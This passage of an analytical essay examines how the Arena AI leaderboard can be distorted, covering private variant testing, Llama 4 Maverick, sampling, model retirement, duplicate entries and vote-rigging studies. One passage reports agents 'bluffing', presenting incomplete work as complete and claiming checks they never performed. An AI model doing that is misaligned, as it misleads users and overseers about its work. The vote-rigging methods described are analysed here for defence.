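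Random carelessness among voters does less harm than tastes or mistakes they share. If 30% of voters click at random, a model that should win 60% of its battles wins 57%. Its lead shrinks from 70 rating points to 49, but the order of the models stays the same, and about twice as many votes restore the lost precision. This is probably why a crowd of hurried amateurs can produce a sensible ranking of models that differ a lot.

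More votes make a ranking more representative only if they come from different kinds of people. In July 2026 Arena introduced AutoEval, which trains a model on past votes and uses it, instead of people, to vote on new releases in under an hour. For models released after its training data ended, AutoEval's ranking had a correlation above 0.98 with the ranking from live votes. But AutoEval predicts voters' preferences, so if voters overlooked false claims, the votes of a model that imitates them well will tend not to penalize those claims either.

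### What an operator gives up by making voting easy

The Berkeley experts spent about four minutes on each battle. At that pace, Arena's 82 million votes would have taken about 5.5 million hours. An arena that asked voters to take this much care would have far fewer visitors and far less to sell. Arena instead invites people to vote as often as they like.

A platform could exclude careless voters, but they are hard to identify. Chiang and colleagues tried a statistical test on 25 users who had typed gibberish or repeated the same words, and on 25 ordinary users. At the stricter of two settings, the test caught 13 of the first group and wrongly flagged one of the second. The test compares a user's votes with earlier votes on the same pairs of models, so someone who always picks the longer answer would often vote like the crowd and pass. It could help against some deliberate false votes, but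 it can't detect a bias that most voters share.

Chiang and colleagues saw voting jump whenever Arena added new models. An operator that wants visitors to return also has a reason to show popular models often and weak ones rarely. Uneven sampling doesn't by itself bias the scores, because the regression can reweight unequal numbers of battles, but it leaves less popular models with wider margins of error. Critics dispute how fairly Arena has shared battles among developers. There can also be good statistical reasons to sample unevenly. In a simulation by Chiang and colleagues, choosing the most informative pairs cut the votes needed for a given precision on win rates from 6,800 to 4,400.

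Some rivals have tried to give voters more reason to choose carefully. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a chat interface that encourages users, after a comparison, to continue with the winning model. A user who picks a bad answer may then have to keep talking to the model that gave it. Scale AI adjusts for loading time as well as length and formatting, presumably because users rate models lower when they reply slowly.

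Yupp paid its voters. Users could test some 800 models free, according to TechCrunch's *Yupp.ai shuts down less than a year after launching with $33M*, and 1.3 million people signed up. They earned credits for feedback, and YesPress reports in a history of the company that users in more than 200 countries could receive rewards in stablecoins (cryptocurrency tied to an ordinary currency). Several AI developers bought the resulting data.

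Paying users can encourage effort, but it also attracts people who want the money. Users were soon swapping advice on how to earn it. *The Ultimate Guide to Contributing Value to Yupp.ai* (2025) advised readers to provide rich, varied feedback and avoid mindless repetition. Yupp could check whether feedback was long and varied, but it couldn't directly check whether users really preferred the answers they picked. No study seems to have compared Yupp's votes with experts' judgments, so nobody can say whether the rewards made its votes better or worse than Arena's unpaid ones.

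Yupp announced its closure in March 2026 and shut down on 15 April. Its founders said that it hadn't found a strong enough market. Failory, a newsletter about start-ups, says Yupp collected millions of preferences a month and argues that users tired of comparing answers while developers turned to specialists with doctorates. Poor vote quality is at most part of the explanation, because Arena was selling crowd feedback in the same months and its revenue was growing quickly.

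### From votes to tasks

Arena has also moved some of its measurement away from votes. In June 2026 it launched Agent Mode, where users give an AI agent a longer job, such as debugging a program or researching a question. Arena ranks the models that run these agents without asking anyone to compare two answers. It assigns a model to each session at random, so no model can rise by attracting easy jobs. It then takes the average outcome of a model's sessions and subtracts the average for a randomly chosen model. Agent Mode handled 160,480 tasks in one week, so imprecision is unlikely to be the main problem.

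The launch version averages five signals. Three depend on whether users press approve or disapprove, whether they praise the agent more than they complain, and whether they accept its fix after correcting it. The other two come from the computer's records, which show how quickly the agent recovers from a failed command and whether it tries to use tools that don't exist. An agent can't raise its score on these two by charming users. But they measure how smoothly the work went, so an agent could score well on both and still deliver the wrong analysis.

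Random assignment doesn't help when users approve of bad work. Arena uses the term "bluffing" for agents presenting incomplete work as complete, and its Alignment Index of October 2026 found agents claiming checks they never performed. A user who believes such an agent may press approve and discover the problem only after the session ends. Bluffing could therefore raise an agent's score on the signals that depend on users.

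Approval also differs from a vote between two answers because users judge the agent against their own expectations, which change. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, examined 1.26 million Arena votes on pairs of models that stayed the same from May 2023 to August 2024. The share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.7 percentage points a month, even when the same voter judged the same pair again. Votes between two answers were more stable, since the stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend in 2024. Agent Mode's ranking should remain valid despite this drift as long as it compares models that users tried in the same period, and Arena gives recent sessions more weight. But an approval rate from June would still be a poor baseline for one from November.

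Arena reports 95% intervals for its agent scores, but its launch post includes no comparison with independent judgments of whether the agents had done the job. Arena revised the signals used for the scores in November 2026, when it introduced an Agent Arena Index. It could test the scores by having experts check a random sample of finished tasks, as the Berkeley team did with its 160 battles. This would cost more than the Berkeley test because properly checking a program or a financial analysis can take hours, and the customers paying for Agent Mode data may never ask for it.

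## How much can private testing before release raise a model's score?

Model developers can test several private variants on Arena, release the one that voters liked best and leave the other scores unpublished. This best-of-N selection inflates the winner's score if the winner was partly lucky. Developers also learn what Arena's voters like, which may differ from what makes a model useful elsewhere.

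### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, which immediately ranked second on Arena, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. But voters had judged a different model from the one Meta released. Meta's announcement had credited the score of 1417 to an "experimental chat version", a detail Willison missed at first in *Initial impressions of Llama 4* and then added in a correction.

LMArena then tested the version the public could download. By 12 April, that version ranked 32nd, according to The Decoder (2025), a technology news site. *Meta's Maverick AI Falls Short in LM Arena Benchmark Rankings* reports that LMArena also apologised and changed its submission rules.

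The gap of thirty places may represent only a small difference in score, since The Decoder points out that the score differences between models were often marginal. The score of 1417 may also have been quite accurate for the experimental version, which Meta had tuned for conversation, but it was a mistake to read it as the released version's score. Meta had disclosed the difference in a phrase that a careful reader could miss, and LMArena had let the result stand near the top of its ranking.

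### How many private variants were there?

Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues published *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a study of Arena covering 2 million battles and 243 models from 42 developers. They concluded that private testing, uneven sampling and the unannounced retirement of models had skewed the ranking in favour of a few large companies.

Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, a developer whose models compete on Arena. Others came from universities and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit that also has models there. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, quotes their account of how the study began. In late 2024 they noticed that Cohere's Aya Expanse was getting fewer battles than they expected. They asked the organisers why and learned that some developers were privately testing several variants at once. The researchers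 therefore had a grievance as well as data, and Arena had reason to resist their conclusions because it was becoming a company that same month.

Singh and colleagues looked for private variants with a script that took part in about 150 battles a day between January and March 2025, 5,864 in all. In most of them, the script asked both models who they were. Arena discards votes from battles in which a model reveals its identity, so the script should have had little effect on the scores. From the answers, they identified 64 private variants from ten developers. On the main ranking, Meta had 27, Google 10 and Amazon 7. Meta had another 16 on Arena's ranking for models that interpret images.

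A model's answer about who made it can be wrong. LMArena was testing some routers, programs that pass each prompt to another company's model, and their answers identified them as ChatGPT or a Google model. The researchers caught that error and may have missed others. But the answers from several of Meta's variants named Meta or Llama dozens of times, and LMArena didn't dispute the count in its point-by-point reply.

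Arena disputed the claim that its policy was secret, and it was largely right. LMSYS rules last updated in May 2024 allowed developers to test unreleased models anonymously and get the results privately. Arena dates that policy to 1 March 2024. However, the 2024 rules don't explicitly say that a developer may test many versions of one model and pick between them, and Arena didn't promise to make this explicit until after the study appeared.

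Arena also rejected the charge of favouritism. It wrote that any developer can submit as many variants as it likes if there is capacity, and that large companies submit more because they build more. It had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. Some of the Cohere models were part of the study itself. The script also found single private variants from smaller companies such as Reka and StepFun, so testing wasn't limited to large companies. It found none from university groups, which may have had fewer versions to test or may not have known that they could. In a statement quoted by The Decoder, Arena said it was "trying to satisfy all requests" within its capacity, which means it has to choose between developers when requests exceed that capacity.

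The study's biggest gap is that the researchers couldn't see the private scores. Nobody outside Meta and Arena knows how the 27 variants scored, whether Meta tested them side by side or one after another, or how much the Arena results influenced its choice. 404 Media's *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* described the ranking as "frequently manipulated by powerful companies". The data show that large companies had the opportunity to manipulate it and that Meta tested many variants, but not how often any company gained from private testing.

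### How much comes from luck

Suppose a developer tests ten equally good variants and collects 1,000 votes on each. The standard error of each score is about 11 points, so some variants score above their true level by luck and others below. The developer picks the highest. If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, the winner's score is too high on average by

overstatement = e(N) × s

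Here s is the standard error of one score, and e(N) is the average value of the largest of N draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The overstatement is about 17 points for ten draws, where e(N) is 1.54, and about 22 points for 27 draws, where e(N) is 2.00.

| Equal variants tested | 1,000 votes each | 3,000 votes each | 10,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points | 4 points | 2 points |
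| 10 | 17 | 10 | 5 |
| 27 | 22 | 13 | 7 |
| 50 | 25 | 14 | 8 |

Only 26 points separated first place from tenth in November 2026, so an error of 22 points would matter a great deal if it lasted.

Arena puts the gain at about 11 points for 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The formula above gives 14. Singh and colleagues get about 18 for the same case because they replace e(N) with √(2 ln N), which is too high when N is this small. For equal variants, Arena's estimate and theirs therefore differ by only about seven points.

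The public argument was about a much bigger number, with Arena objecting to a claim that private testing could add 100 points or more. In the second version of the paper, a summary box gives a simulated gain of about 100 points from 10 variants, while the main text and an appendix give about 50 points from 20. These results can't both come from the same simulation, because testing more variants can't lower the expected best score. The abstract and slides for NeurIPS 2025, the machine learning conference that accepted the paper, give no figure for the simulated gain.

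The 100-point figure is probably left over from an earlier simulation. In a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena complained that the researchers had drawn scores from a normal distribution around 1200, with a spread they had chosen, and had never simulated any votes. The second version describes simulated battles and a fitted Bradley–Terry model. That is an improvement, but the estimated gain still depends on how much the researchers assume the variants differ. A gain of 50 points from 20 variants requires scores with a standard deviation of about 27 points. A gain of 100 points from 10 variants requires 65, which seems a lot for versions of one model.

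The part of the gain that comes from luck shrinks as new votes arrive, because luck in the test doesn't carry over to new voters. Suppose the best of 27 variants finishes its test with 1,000 votes and a score that is 22 points too high on average. If Arena pools old and new votes, another 1,000 votes cut the overstatement to 11 points, and 9,000 cut it to about 2. If Arena drops the test votes and starts again, the overstatement disappears at once, though the score is less precise until enough new votes come in. Arena is therefore right that this bias shrinks towards zero, but it can still be large on launch day, when the developer writes its announcement.

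### Two tests on the live site

In March 2025, Singh and colleagues also privately tested two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a small Cohere model that handles images. They didn't tell Arena that the copies were the same. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them.

Arena replied, correctly, that the confidence intervals overlap and the result is ordinary statistical noise. With margins of about 21 points on each score, two identical models would end up at least 17 points apart more than a quarter of the time. But this doesn't answer the researchers' point that a developer who can see both scores may publish the higher one. The test shows that noise can move a model past four rivals, but a single pair of scores is too little to estimate how much developers usually gain.

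They then submitted two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both of which had looked strong in Cohere's own tests. The versions scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Noise is a less likely explanation for this 38-point gap. If the reported margins are 95% intervals, the true difference is probably between 4 and 72 points. Cohere could have gained a real advantage on Arena by choosing the second version, even though its other benchmarks gave it little reason to prefer either.

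### When voters really do prefer the winner

Suppose a developer tests ten variants with 1,000 votes each, and the variants' true Arena scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, a value Singh and colleagues use in one of their examples. On average, the winner scores about 35 points above the typical variant. About 8 of those points are luck and will fade as new votes come in, but the other 27 will remain because they reflect voters' actual preference for that variant.

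The main disagreement is whether those 27 points count as distortion. In *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena argues that one purpose of a benchmark is to help developers pick their best model. This is a good answer to one of the study's simulations, in which a weaker family of models outranks a stronger one because its developer tested many variants and the rival tested one. Arena ranks the models that people can use, so if the weaker family's best model beats the only one its rival submitted, that model should rank higher.

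The answer is weaker if voters' tastes differ from the quality readers care about. Ten variants might differ in how well they reason or how cheerful they sound. Arena voters reward both, so a developer that picks its release by Arena score will tend to get more of each. Selecting this way makes the Arena score a worse measure of usefulness, even though every vote is honest and the confidence interval is narrow.

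This seems to explain Maverick's score better than luck does. Meta had tuned the experimental version for conversation, and more votes would probably have confirmed that people liked it.

Arena answered that it publishes only the score of the model a developer releases. Willison found this answer disappointing because it didn't address the cherry-picking. He wanted a footnote next to each leading model giving the number of variants its developer had tested and the scores of those it didn't release. This would have helped readers tell a developer whose versions all did well from one that had only one good score in 27 attempts.

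### Who gets the battles

Singh and colleagues report that on some days in early 2025, a single model took part in a third of the battles that the script sampled. The maximum daily sampling rates were 34% for Google and OpenAI, 22% for xAI, 18% for Meta and 3.3% for Reka.

These maximums exaggerate the inequality. Each is the highest rate any of a developer's models reached on a single day, in samples of 100 to about 200 battles. The script found 25 Google models on the main ranking and one from Reka, so Google had many more chances of an unusually high day. This is the same selection effect that the researchers criticise in private testing. OpenAI's 34% comes from the day after it released GPT-4.5, when users would have wanted to try it.

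Some individual days are harder to explain away. On 31 January 2025, two private Google variants filled 88 of the 304 places in the sampled battles. On 19 March, a private Meta variant called Gaia appeared in 27 of 151 battles, while OLMo 2 32B, a new open-source model from Ai2, appeared in 5, its highest rate in the sample.

Arena said it shows the best models more often, whoever built them, to improve the user experience. That could explain GPT-4.5 but doesn't obviously explain the private variants, whose quality nobody knows before the test. The researchers suggest a simpler reason, that Arena gives new models extra battles and private variants are always new. If so, a developer that enters more variants gets more battles without anyone meaning to favour it. However, OLMo was also new and didn't benefit.

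Sampling also affects how much data each developer collects. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates that the top two developers received 19.2% and 20.4% of all Arena data, while 83 open-weight models (those that anyone can download) together received 29.7%. Arena objected to the study's separate figure of 8.8% for open-source models because it left out open-weight models such as Llama and Gemma. Arena put the share for both kinds at 40.9%. The study's 8.8% and 29.7% add up to 38.5%, so the two sides roughly agree once they define "open" the same way.

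### Does the data help developers score higher?

A developer that runs a model on its own servers receives the user's prompt whenever the model answers in a battle. Developers whose models run elsewhere could ask Arena for up to 20% of the data on their models. According to Singh and colleagues, the share of prompts Cohere collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4% when it ran three variants instead of one.

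Old prompts are useful to developers because users repeat some of them. Of the prompts Cohere's models received in December 2024, 7.3% came up again word for word in January 2025, or 9% counting near-duplicates. A developer with a large sample of one month's prompts has therefore seen part of the next month's test, though more than 90% will be new.

To measure the benefit, the researchers trained three copies of a small Cohere model, varying only the share of training data that came from Arena battles. They compared each copy with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts that Arena's team had picked from user submissions. GPT-4o chose the better answer each time.

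| Arena's share of the training data | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, barely changed. The study's much-quoted gain of 112% comes from ArenaHard, where the win rate slightly more than doubled.

Arena responded that ArenaHard is a different test from Arena. ArenaHard uses a fixed set of questions and a language model as the judge, so no human voted on these answers. The researchers defend using it by citing a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard results and Arena rankings. But that correlation describes models in general and might not hold for a model that has just trained on Arena conversations. A test with real voters would have been much stronger evidence.

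Another weakness is that the experiment included no comparison with training on real conversations from another chatbot, which might have produced much of the same improvement. The rest of the training data covered instruction-following, several languages, mathematics and code. The experiment supports the claim that Arena data helps a small model with Arena-like prompts, but it provides little evidence of how much a leading developer would gain from more Arena data. Such a developer already has hundreds of millions of its own users' conversations to learn from.

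Arena doesn't regard such gains as a problem. In the statement quoted by The Decoder, it said that if testing and data help models suit millions of people's preferences, "that's a positive thing".

### Models that stop appearing

Arena can't keep every old model in circulation, because each one takes battles away from newer ones. In spring 2025 its public code listed 47 models as retired. Singh and colleagues counted 205 of the 243 public models as retired in practice, because those 205 averaged ten battles or fewer between 3 March and 23 April. These models kept their scores on the ranking but received almost no new votes.

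The researchers say that this hurt open models most. By their count, Arena had retired 89% of open-source models and 87.8% of open-weight ones, against 80% of proprietary models. That difference is modest, and the percentages don't adjust for the models' age or strength. If open models were older or weaker on average, an even-handed operator would also have retired more of them. The complaint about the gap between 47 and 205 is more convincing, because readers couldn't tell which scores were still receiving votes.

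Retiring models can distort the ranking of those that remain when users' questions change. Russian prompts, for instance, rose from 1% of Arena's total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. A model that is good at Russian but was retired in 2023 keeps a score based mostly on English. Retirement also distorts other models' scores. Suppose model B easily beat model D on the old questions but would lose to it on the new ones. If D is retired, B keeps its old wins and is never compared with D again.

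Singh and colleagues simulated this with four models, A to D, and two kinds of task. B beat D 90% of the time on one task and 20% on the other, and the mix of battles shifted from the first task to the second. Retiring D halfway through changed the final order, placing B and C too high and A and D too low. The researchers chose those win rates to make the effect visible, so the simulation doesn't measure how large the effect is on Arena. Language models that do well on one kind of question also tend to do well on others, which should make the effect smaller there.

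### What Arena changed

Singh and colleagues made five recommendations. Arena immediately accepted some of the criticism and promised to mark retired models. It also promised that if a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would label the released model's score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in after release. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated on 30 April 2026, contains its rules a year later.

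| Recommendation by Singh and colleagues | Arena's policy in April 2026 | Adopted? |
|---|---|---|
| Ban the withdrawal of scores; show every tested variant and how many there were | Developers get private results and may withdraw a variant during testing | No |
| Set a public limit on private variants per developer | Developers may test several, "subject to our system's constraints" | No |
| Use clear retirement rules that outsiders can check | A public list of retired models, but only examples of reasons for retirement | Partly |
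| Sample models so as to reduce uncertainty in the scores | Usually equal chances for public models, with extra battles for new or leading ones | No |
| Publish all tested models, retirements and sampling rates | A public list of retirements and a log of changes in method; no list of private variants | Partly |

Arena tests a private variant until its score settles, which takes at least 1,000 votes and usually more, or until the developer withdraws it. Arena then gives the developer the result and removes the variant. If the developer later releases that model, Arena marks its score as preliminary until it has collected "enough fresh votes". This rule covers any privately tested model, whereas Arena's 2025 promise applied only after more than ten parallel tests. The rule is also vaguer, because it no longer specifies 2,000 votes. The preliminary label addresses scores that were high by luck,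 but not variants that won because they suit voters' tastes.

Arena's rules now make it harder for developers to repeat what happened with Maverick. A developer that wants a public score before general release must confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release, and must make that model available within two weeks of the score. If the released version differs, Arena removes the model from the ranking until it can test the released version.

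The 2026 policy also quantifies the "sizable portion" of sampling that LMArena had promised to public and open-source models. At least 20% of battles must be between public models only, and the remaining battles must each include at least one public model. Unreleased models may therefore appear in up to 80% of battles and write up to 40% of the answers that users see. The policy sets no separate minimum for open-source models.

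Arena also gives developers conversation data from their private tests to help them improve their models. In 2024, LMSYS limited the samples it gave developers to 20% of the votes and promised to publish the same data later. The 2026 policy includes neither commitment. That is a loss for smaller developers and outside researchers, because public data was their best way of catching up with companies that run many tests.

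Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* is an undated version of the rules, probably from June 2026 or later because it also covers Agent Mode. It keeps the private testing rules essentially unchanged but no longer mentions extra battles for new and leading models. It refers only to adjustments for "leaderboard integrity and overall user experience", which makes the sampling harder for an outsider to check.

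### Could revenue have caused this?

Arena's sales can't have been the reason it began private testing, because the policy dates from March 2024 and the paid service from September 2025. Meta tested its 27 variants in early 2025, also before the paid service began. In 2024, LMSYS said the project was funded entirely by donations of money, cloud credits and API credits (free use of developers' models), with "no strings attached".

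The project still depended on the companies it ranked. Every battle needs two answers, which cost money to generate. If the large developers had stopped giving free access, the university group would have struggled to pay or would have had to drop the models people most wanted to try. The project also had an interest in activity even before it earned money from it, because it needed votes. New models drew voters, and LMSYS gave this as a reason for previewing unreleased ones, writing that doing so "encourages user engagement to collect crucial votes".

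The founders may also have been thinking about starting a business by early 2025. That could have influenced how they handled Meta's requests, but it is less likely to explain rules they had published a year earlier.

Revenue could still be a reason for Arena to keep the practice. Arena has sold private testing since September 2025, so a cap on private variants would limit what it can sell, and publishing every result would make private tests less attractive to buyers. Those are two of the recommendations Arena hasn't adopted. But it was already defending unlimited testing in spring 2025, before it had any such sales, so its current position isn't evidence that it changed its view because of revenue.

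Some of Arena's rules have changed in ways that would help its revenue. Arena used to wait for 2,000 votes before announcing the score of a model it had tested before release, and its stated minimum is now 1,000. For the highest-scoring of ten equally good variants, that raises the average overstatement at the minimum vote count from about 12 points to 17. The limit on the data that developers receive has also disappeared. But Arena now marks more scores as preliminary and requires written confirmation from developers that want an early public score, and neither rule makes its service easier to sell. Arena has the private scores that would show how much developers have gained, and it could publish those for two-year-old models with little harm to trade secrets.

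## How easily can rankings be moved by extra entries or false votes?

Developers can also benefit from luck without private tests, by entering several nearly identical models in the public ranking and advertising whichever comes out highest. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) study this strategy in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, under assumptions that favour Arena. In their model, voters are honest, share the same tastes and follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly. Unlimited votes would therefore produce a perfect ranking, but with limited votes, each copy's score has its own random error.

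Suppose ten developers each enter one equally good model, so each developer has a 10% chance of coming first. If one developer adds three copies of its model, it has four of the 13 entries and its chance rises to 31%.

Many real models are close in quality, though not equal. When Hays and colleagues wrote, Arena's top model beat the twentieth in only 58% of battles, which corresponds to a lead of about 56 points. An extra copy of a model gives its developer another chance to win, but it also battles every other model, which shifts all the scores slightly. Hays and colleagues prove that the extra chance outweighs this shift if there are enough models and votes, and if the copied model has a real but uncertain chance of winning a ranking its developer cares about. That could be the overall ranking or a narrower one, such as the ranking of open-weight models.

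One simulation estimated the gain from entering extra copies of a model, using Arena's published scores on 1 January 2026 as the models' true quality and generating new votes. A single extra copy raised some models by about eight places on average in the rankings for coding, expert questions and longer conversations, which had fewer than 30 votes per pair of models. Gains in the main text ranking were much smaller because it had more votes per pair. The best and worst models gained almost nothing, probably because fewer rivals had scores close to theirs. Extra copies are therefore more useful for climbing the middle of a specialised ranking than for taking first place overall.

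The simulations don't show that any developer has submitted near-identical entries to move the rankings. Arena's policy doesn't forbid such entries, but Arena makes them somewhat inconvenient. A listed model must stay available to the public for at least 30 days, and a developer can't stop the test of a public model or hide its score.

### Making developers choose in advance

Hays and colleagues propose a remedy called You-Rank-We-Rank. Each developer first submits a ranking of its own models from best to worst. The arena then collects votes and fits scores as usual. Next, it gives each model the lowest score among that model and those its developer ranked above it. Finally, it ranks all developers' models by these corrected scores.

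Suppose a developer enters models A, B and C, in that order.

| Model | Fitted score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1500 | 1500 |
| B | 1512 | 1500 |
| C | 1490 | 1490 |

B did better than A in the votes, but the developer had put A first, so B's score drops to 1500, the same as A's. The developer's order also breaks ties between its models, so B ranks just behind A. C's score doesn't change because it is already the lowest.

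If B is a copy of A, its extra 12 points were luck, and the developer gets no benefit from them. Putting B first would have kept those points, but the developer couldn't have known that before the vote. On average, the developer's best corrected score is about what a single entry would have earned. Under Arena's present method, the developer always gets the higher of the two scores, which adds about six points when each copy has 1,000 votes.

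Hays and colleagues prove that, with enough models and votes, a developer can gain very little over entering each distinct model once, however it orders its own models. The limit on this gain shrinks with the square root of the number of votes per pair, so quadrupling the votes halves it. In their simulations, entering copies brought almost no benefit on average, though a few models still rose by about two places. The corrected ranking was also more accurate than the current one unless developers were very bad at ordering their own models.

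Developers may have a reason to submit a false order. Suppose A is a closed model and B is a slightly weaker open-weight one, and the developer mainly wants B to lead the open-weight ranking. If the developer truthfully put A first, an unlucky score for A would pull B down, so the developer puts B first. The arena could prevent this by applying the correction separately within each ranking, but the same two models might then appear in opposite orders on different pages. For honest mistakes in the order, Hays and colleagues suggest ignoring it once there are enough votes to separate the models' confidence intervals.

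A more serious weakness is that the proof assumes all entries arrive together, while models join Arena throughout the year. A developer could enter a copy, see its score, then enter another and place it above the first, repeating this until one got a high score by luck. Hays and colleagues acknowledge this problem and leave it to future work. Until someone solves it, the method would work better for a periodic contest than for a live ranking.

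### How few votes decide first place

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change the top-ranked model. In a set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes, removing two changed the leader from one version of GPT-4 to another. Both votes were upsets in which the second-placed version had lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. An upset shifts a model's score more than an expected result does.

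| Data | Votes or games | Removals that changed first place | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 | 0.02% |
| Vision Arena (images) | 29,845 | 28 | 0.09% |
| WebDev Arena (web design) | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench (expert votes) | 3,355 | 92 | 2.7% |

The basketball result suggests that close competition explains much of this fragility, since NBA results don't depend on votes from hurried amateurs. MT-bench was much less fragile, which Huang and colleagues attribute to its expert judges and 80 carefully written questions. It also compared only six models, so larger gaps between them could be part of the reason.

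These numbers are a worst case because the method searches for the votes whose removal would most change the ranking. Removing two votes at random would almost never change the leader. The finding is best read as evidence that the top two models were practically tied, but it also means that a few careless votes could decide which company announces that it ranks first.

Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, extended the test to added and reversed votes. On the same Chatbot Arena data, their search changed the leader by dropping five votes, reversing three or adding nine. On WebDev Arena it needed 179 removals, whereas Huang and colleagues had found that 18 were enough. Neither search is guaranteed to find the smallest possible set, so fewer votes than these might be enough.

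Confidence intervals offer some protection. Oyarhoseini and colleagues found that, across seven datasets, putting one model above another with no overlap between their intervals took about 13 times as many changes as swapping their places. On the Chatbot Arena data, removing two votes swapped the models in 22nd and 23rd place, while removing 19 separated their intervals. Nineteen votes is still a tiny share of the total, though the intervals come from a quick approximation that ignores some sources of error.

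Deleting one influential model from the Chatbot Arena data, along with all its battles (6.2% of the total), changed the rankings of 28 other models, one of them by ten places. Arena keeps old votes when it retires a model, so retirement should have a milder effect. But an operator's ordinary decisions about which models to include can affect a ranking more than a few false votes can.

### False votes and defences

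In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) ran experiments on about 1.7 million historical votes and found that a few hundred false ones could raise a model's rank. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) used an offline simulation to estimate that altering the ranking would take roughly a thousand votes. Arena's three founders co-wrote that paper. Both teams found ways to identify which unnamed model had written an answer.

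By a rough calculation, raising a model's score by 11 points requires a win rate about 1.6 percentage points higher. A model with 10,000 votes would need about 330 false wins to get there, and a new model with 1,000 votes would need only 33. Rankings are therefore easiest to move soon after a launch, when they also get the most attention. However, a typical model appeared in only about 1% of battles at the time, so someone who voted falsely only on that model would have to go through about 33,000 battles to find 330 that included it. False votes in battles between other models can also help, because every vote slightly affects all the scores.

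Limits on how often one person can vote make such an attack much slower. When Arena worked on the paper, it already had these limits, along with bot protection and a system for detecting malicious users, and was adding logins and reCAPTCHA, Google's test for telling people from bots. The researchers concluded that these defences make an attack substantially harder. The estimate of a thousand votes therefore doesn't describe how easily someone could rig Arena today.

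Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, returned to the subject in November 2026, using a public set of more than 100,000 Arena votes on 55 models. They found three ways to raise a model's rank:

- Changing up to 10,000 votes, about a tenth of the total, raised some models by as many as 20 places.
- Adding ten copies of a suitable rival model raised some by up to 15 places.
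- Adding up to 10,000 battles on questions that suited the favoured model also raised some by up to 15 places.

Combining extra entries with favourable questions raised models by up to 45 places, though only nine rose by more than ten.

Asking questions that favour one model may be the hardest of these methods to police, because every vote can be honest. If a model is unusually good in one language, supporters who always write in that language will raise its overall score. A model with many fans in one country could gain in the same way without anyone planning it.

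Fleisig and colleagues didn't try these methods on a live ranking, and their main voting results assume that the cheater knows which models are answering. They found that the effort needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of votes in a ranking. Moving a model up two or three places took at most 2% of the votes in their data. Arena's main text ranking has more than 5 million votes, so the same share would be about 100,000. Its smaller rankings for code and search are more exposed because they have roughly as many votes as the study's data.

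Some proposed defences change how scores are calculated. When wins by strong models were given more weight, the largest gain from extra entries fell from 15 places to eight, but the average gain rose from 2.7 places to 2.8. An arena could also sort questions into groups and give each group equal weight, so that a large number of questions in one language would count for less. Other defences change the site, for example by requiring verified accounts or preventing people from viewing many battles without voting.

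### What an operator gains by policing

Requiring verified accounts would also put off honest visitors, which would immediately reduce an operator's activity. False votes add to the totals that Arena publishes as evidence of growth. An operator that adopts strict checks is therefore certain to lose activity in order to prevent a scandal that might never happen.

Arena still has good commercial reasons to stop crude abuse. Every battle uses two model answers that someone has to pay for, whereas a fake visitor costs an advertising-funded website almost nothing. Developers that buy voting data to improve their models don't want false votes in it. Evidence of a rigged first place would also damage Arena's reputation far more than an argument about margins of error.

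Arena has less reason to welcome duplicate public entries than private variants, which it can charge for, because the duplicates bring in no fee and use up battles. It now accepts only "first-party foundation models", a condition missing from its April 2026 policy. This should stop outsiders from entering altered copies of other companies' models. Arena may also retire a model when a newer one in the same series appears. A developer could still enter several similar models at once, and Arena has some reason to accept them because new entries attract voters.

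Operators have the least incentive to police abuse that looks like ordinary use. An operator that discarded votes from a group of enthusiastic supporters would lose activity and probably annoy real users.

Arena doesn't say in its current policy how it detects false votes or how many it discards. It does publish its ranking code, a log of changes in method and a fraction of its data. Outsiders can check the code and look for odd patterns in the published sample, but they can't recompute the live ranking from a fraction of the votes, so Arena's claim that "anyone can audit our leaderboard using publicly released data" is too strong. Arena could publish the number of votes it discards each month without revealing its detection methods.

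### Betting on the ranking

Traders on the prediction markets Polymarket and Kalshi bet on which company or model will be first in Arena's text ranking at a set time. Monthly trading in Polymarket's main contract peaked at $36.3 million in December 2025 and had fallen to $4.2 million by October 2026, according to DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November’s best AI model* (2026). Its monthly figures from August 2025 to October 2026 add up to about $202 million on Polymarket and $12 million on Kalshi.

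Polymarket Explorer, a site that tracks trades, shows $447,000 of trading in a December 2025 contract on "Company B", a placeholder that Polymarket could later replace with a real company's name. Much less money than that was ever at risk, because traders can buy and sell the same contract many times. Some trading may also have been fake. Fortune (2025) reported on research at Columbia that found signs of wash trading, in which people trade between related accounts without taking any real risk. The researchers stressed that their figures were estimates.

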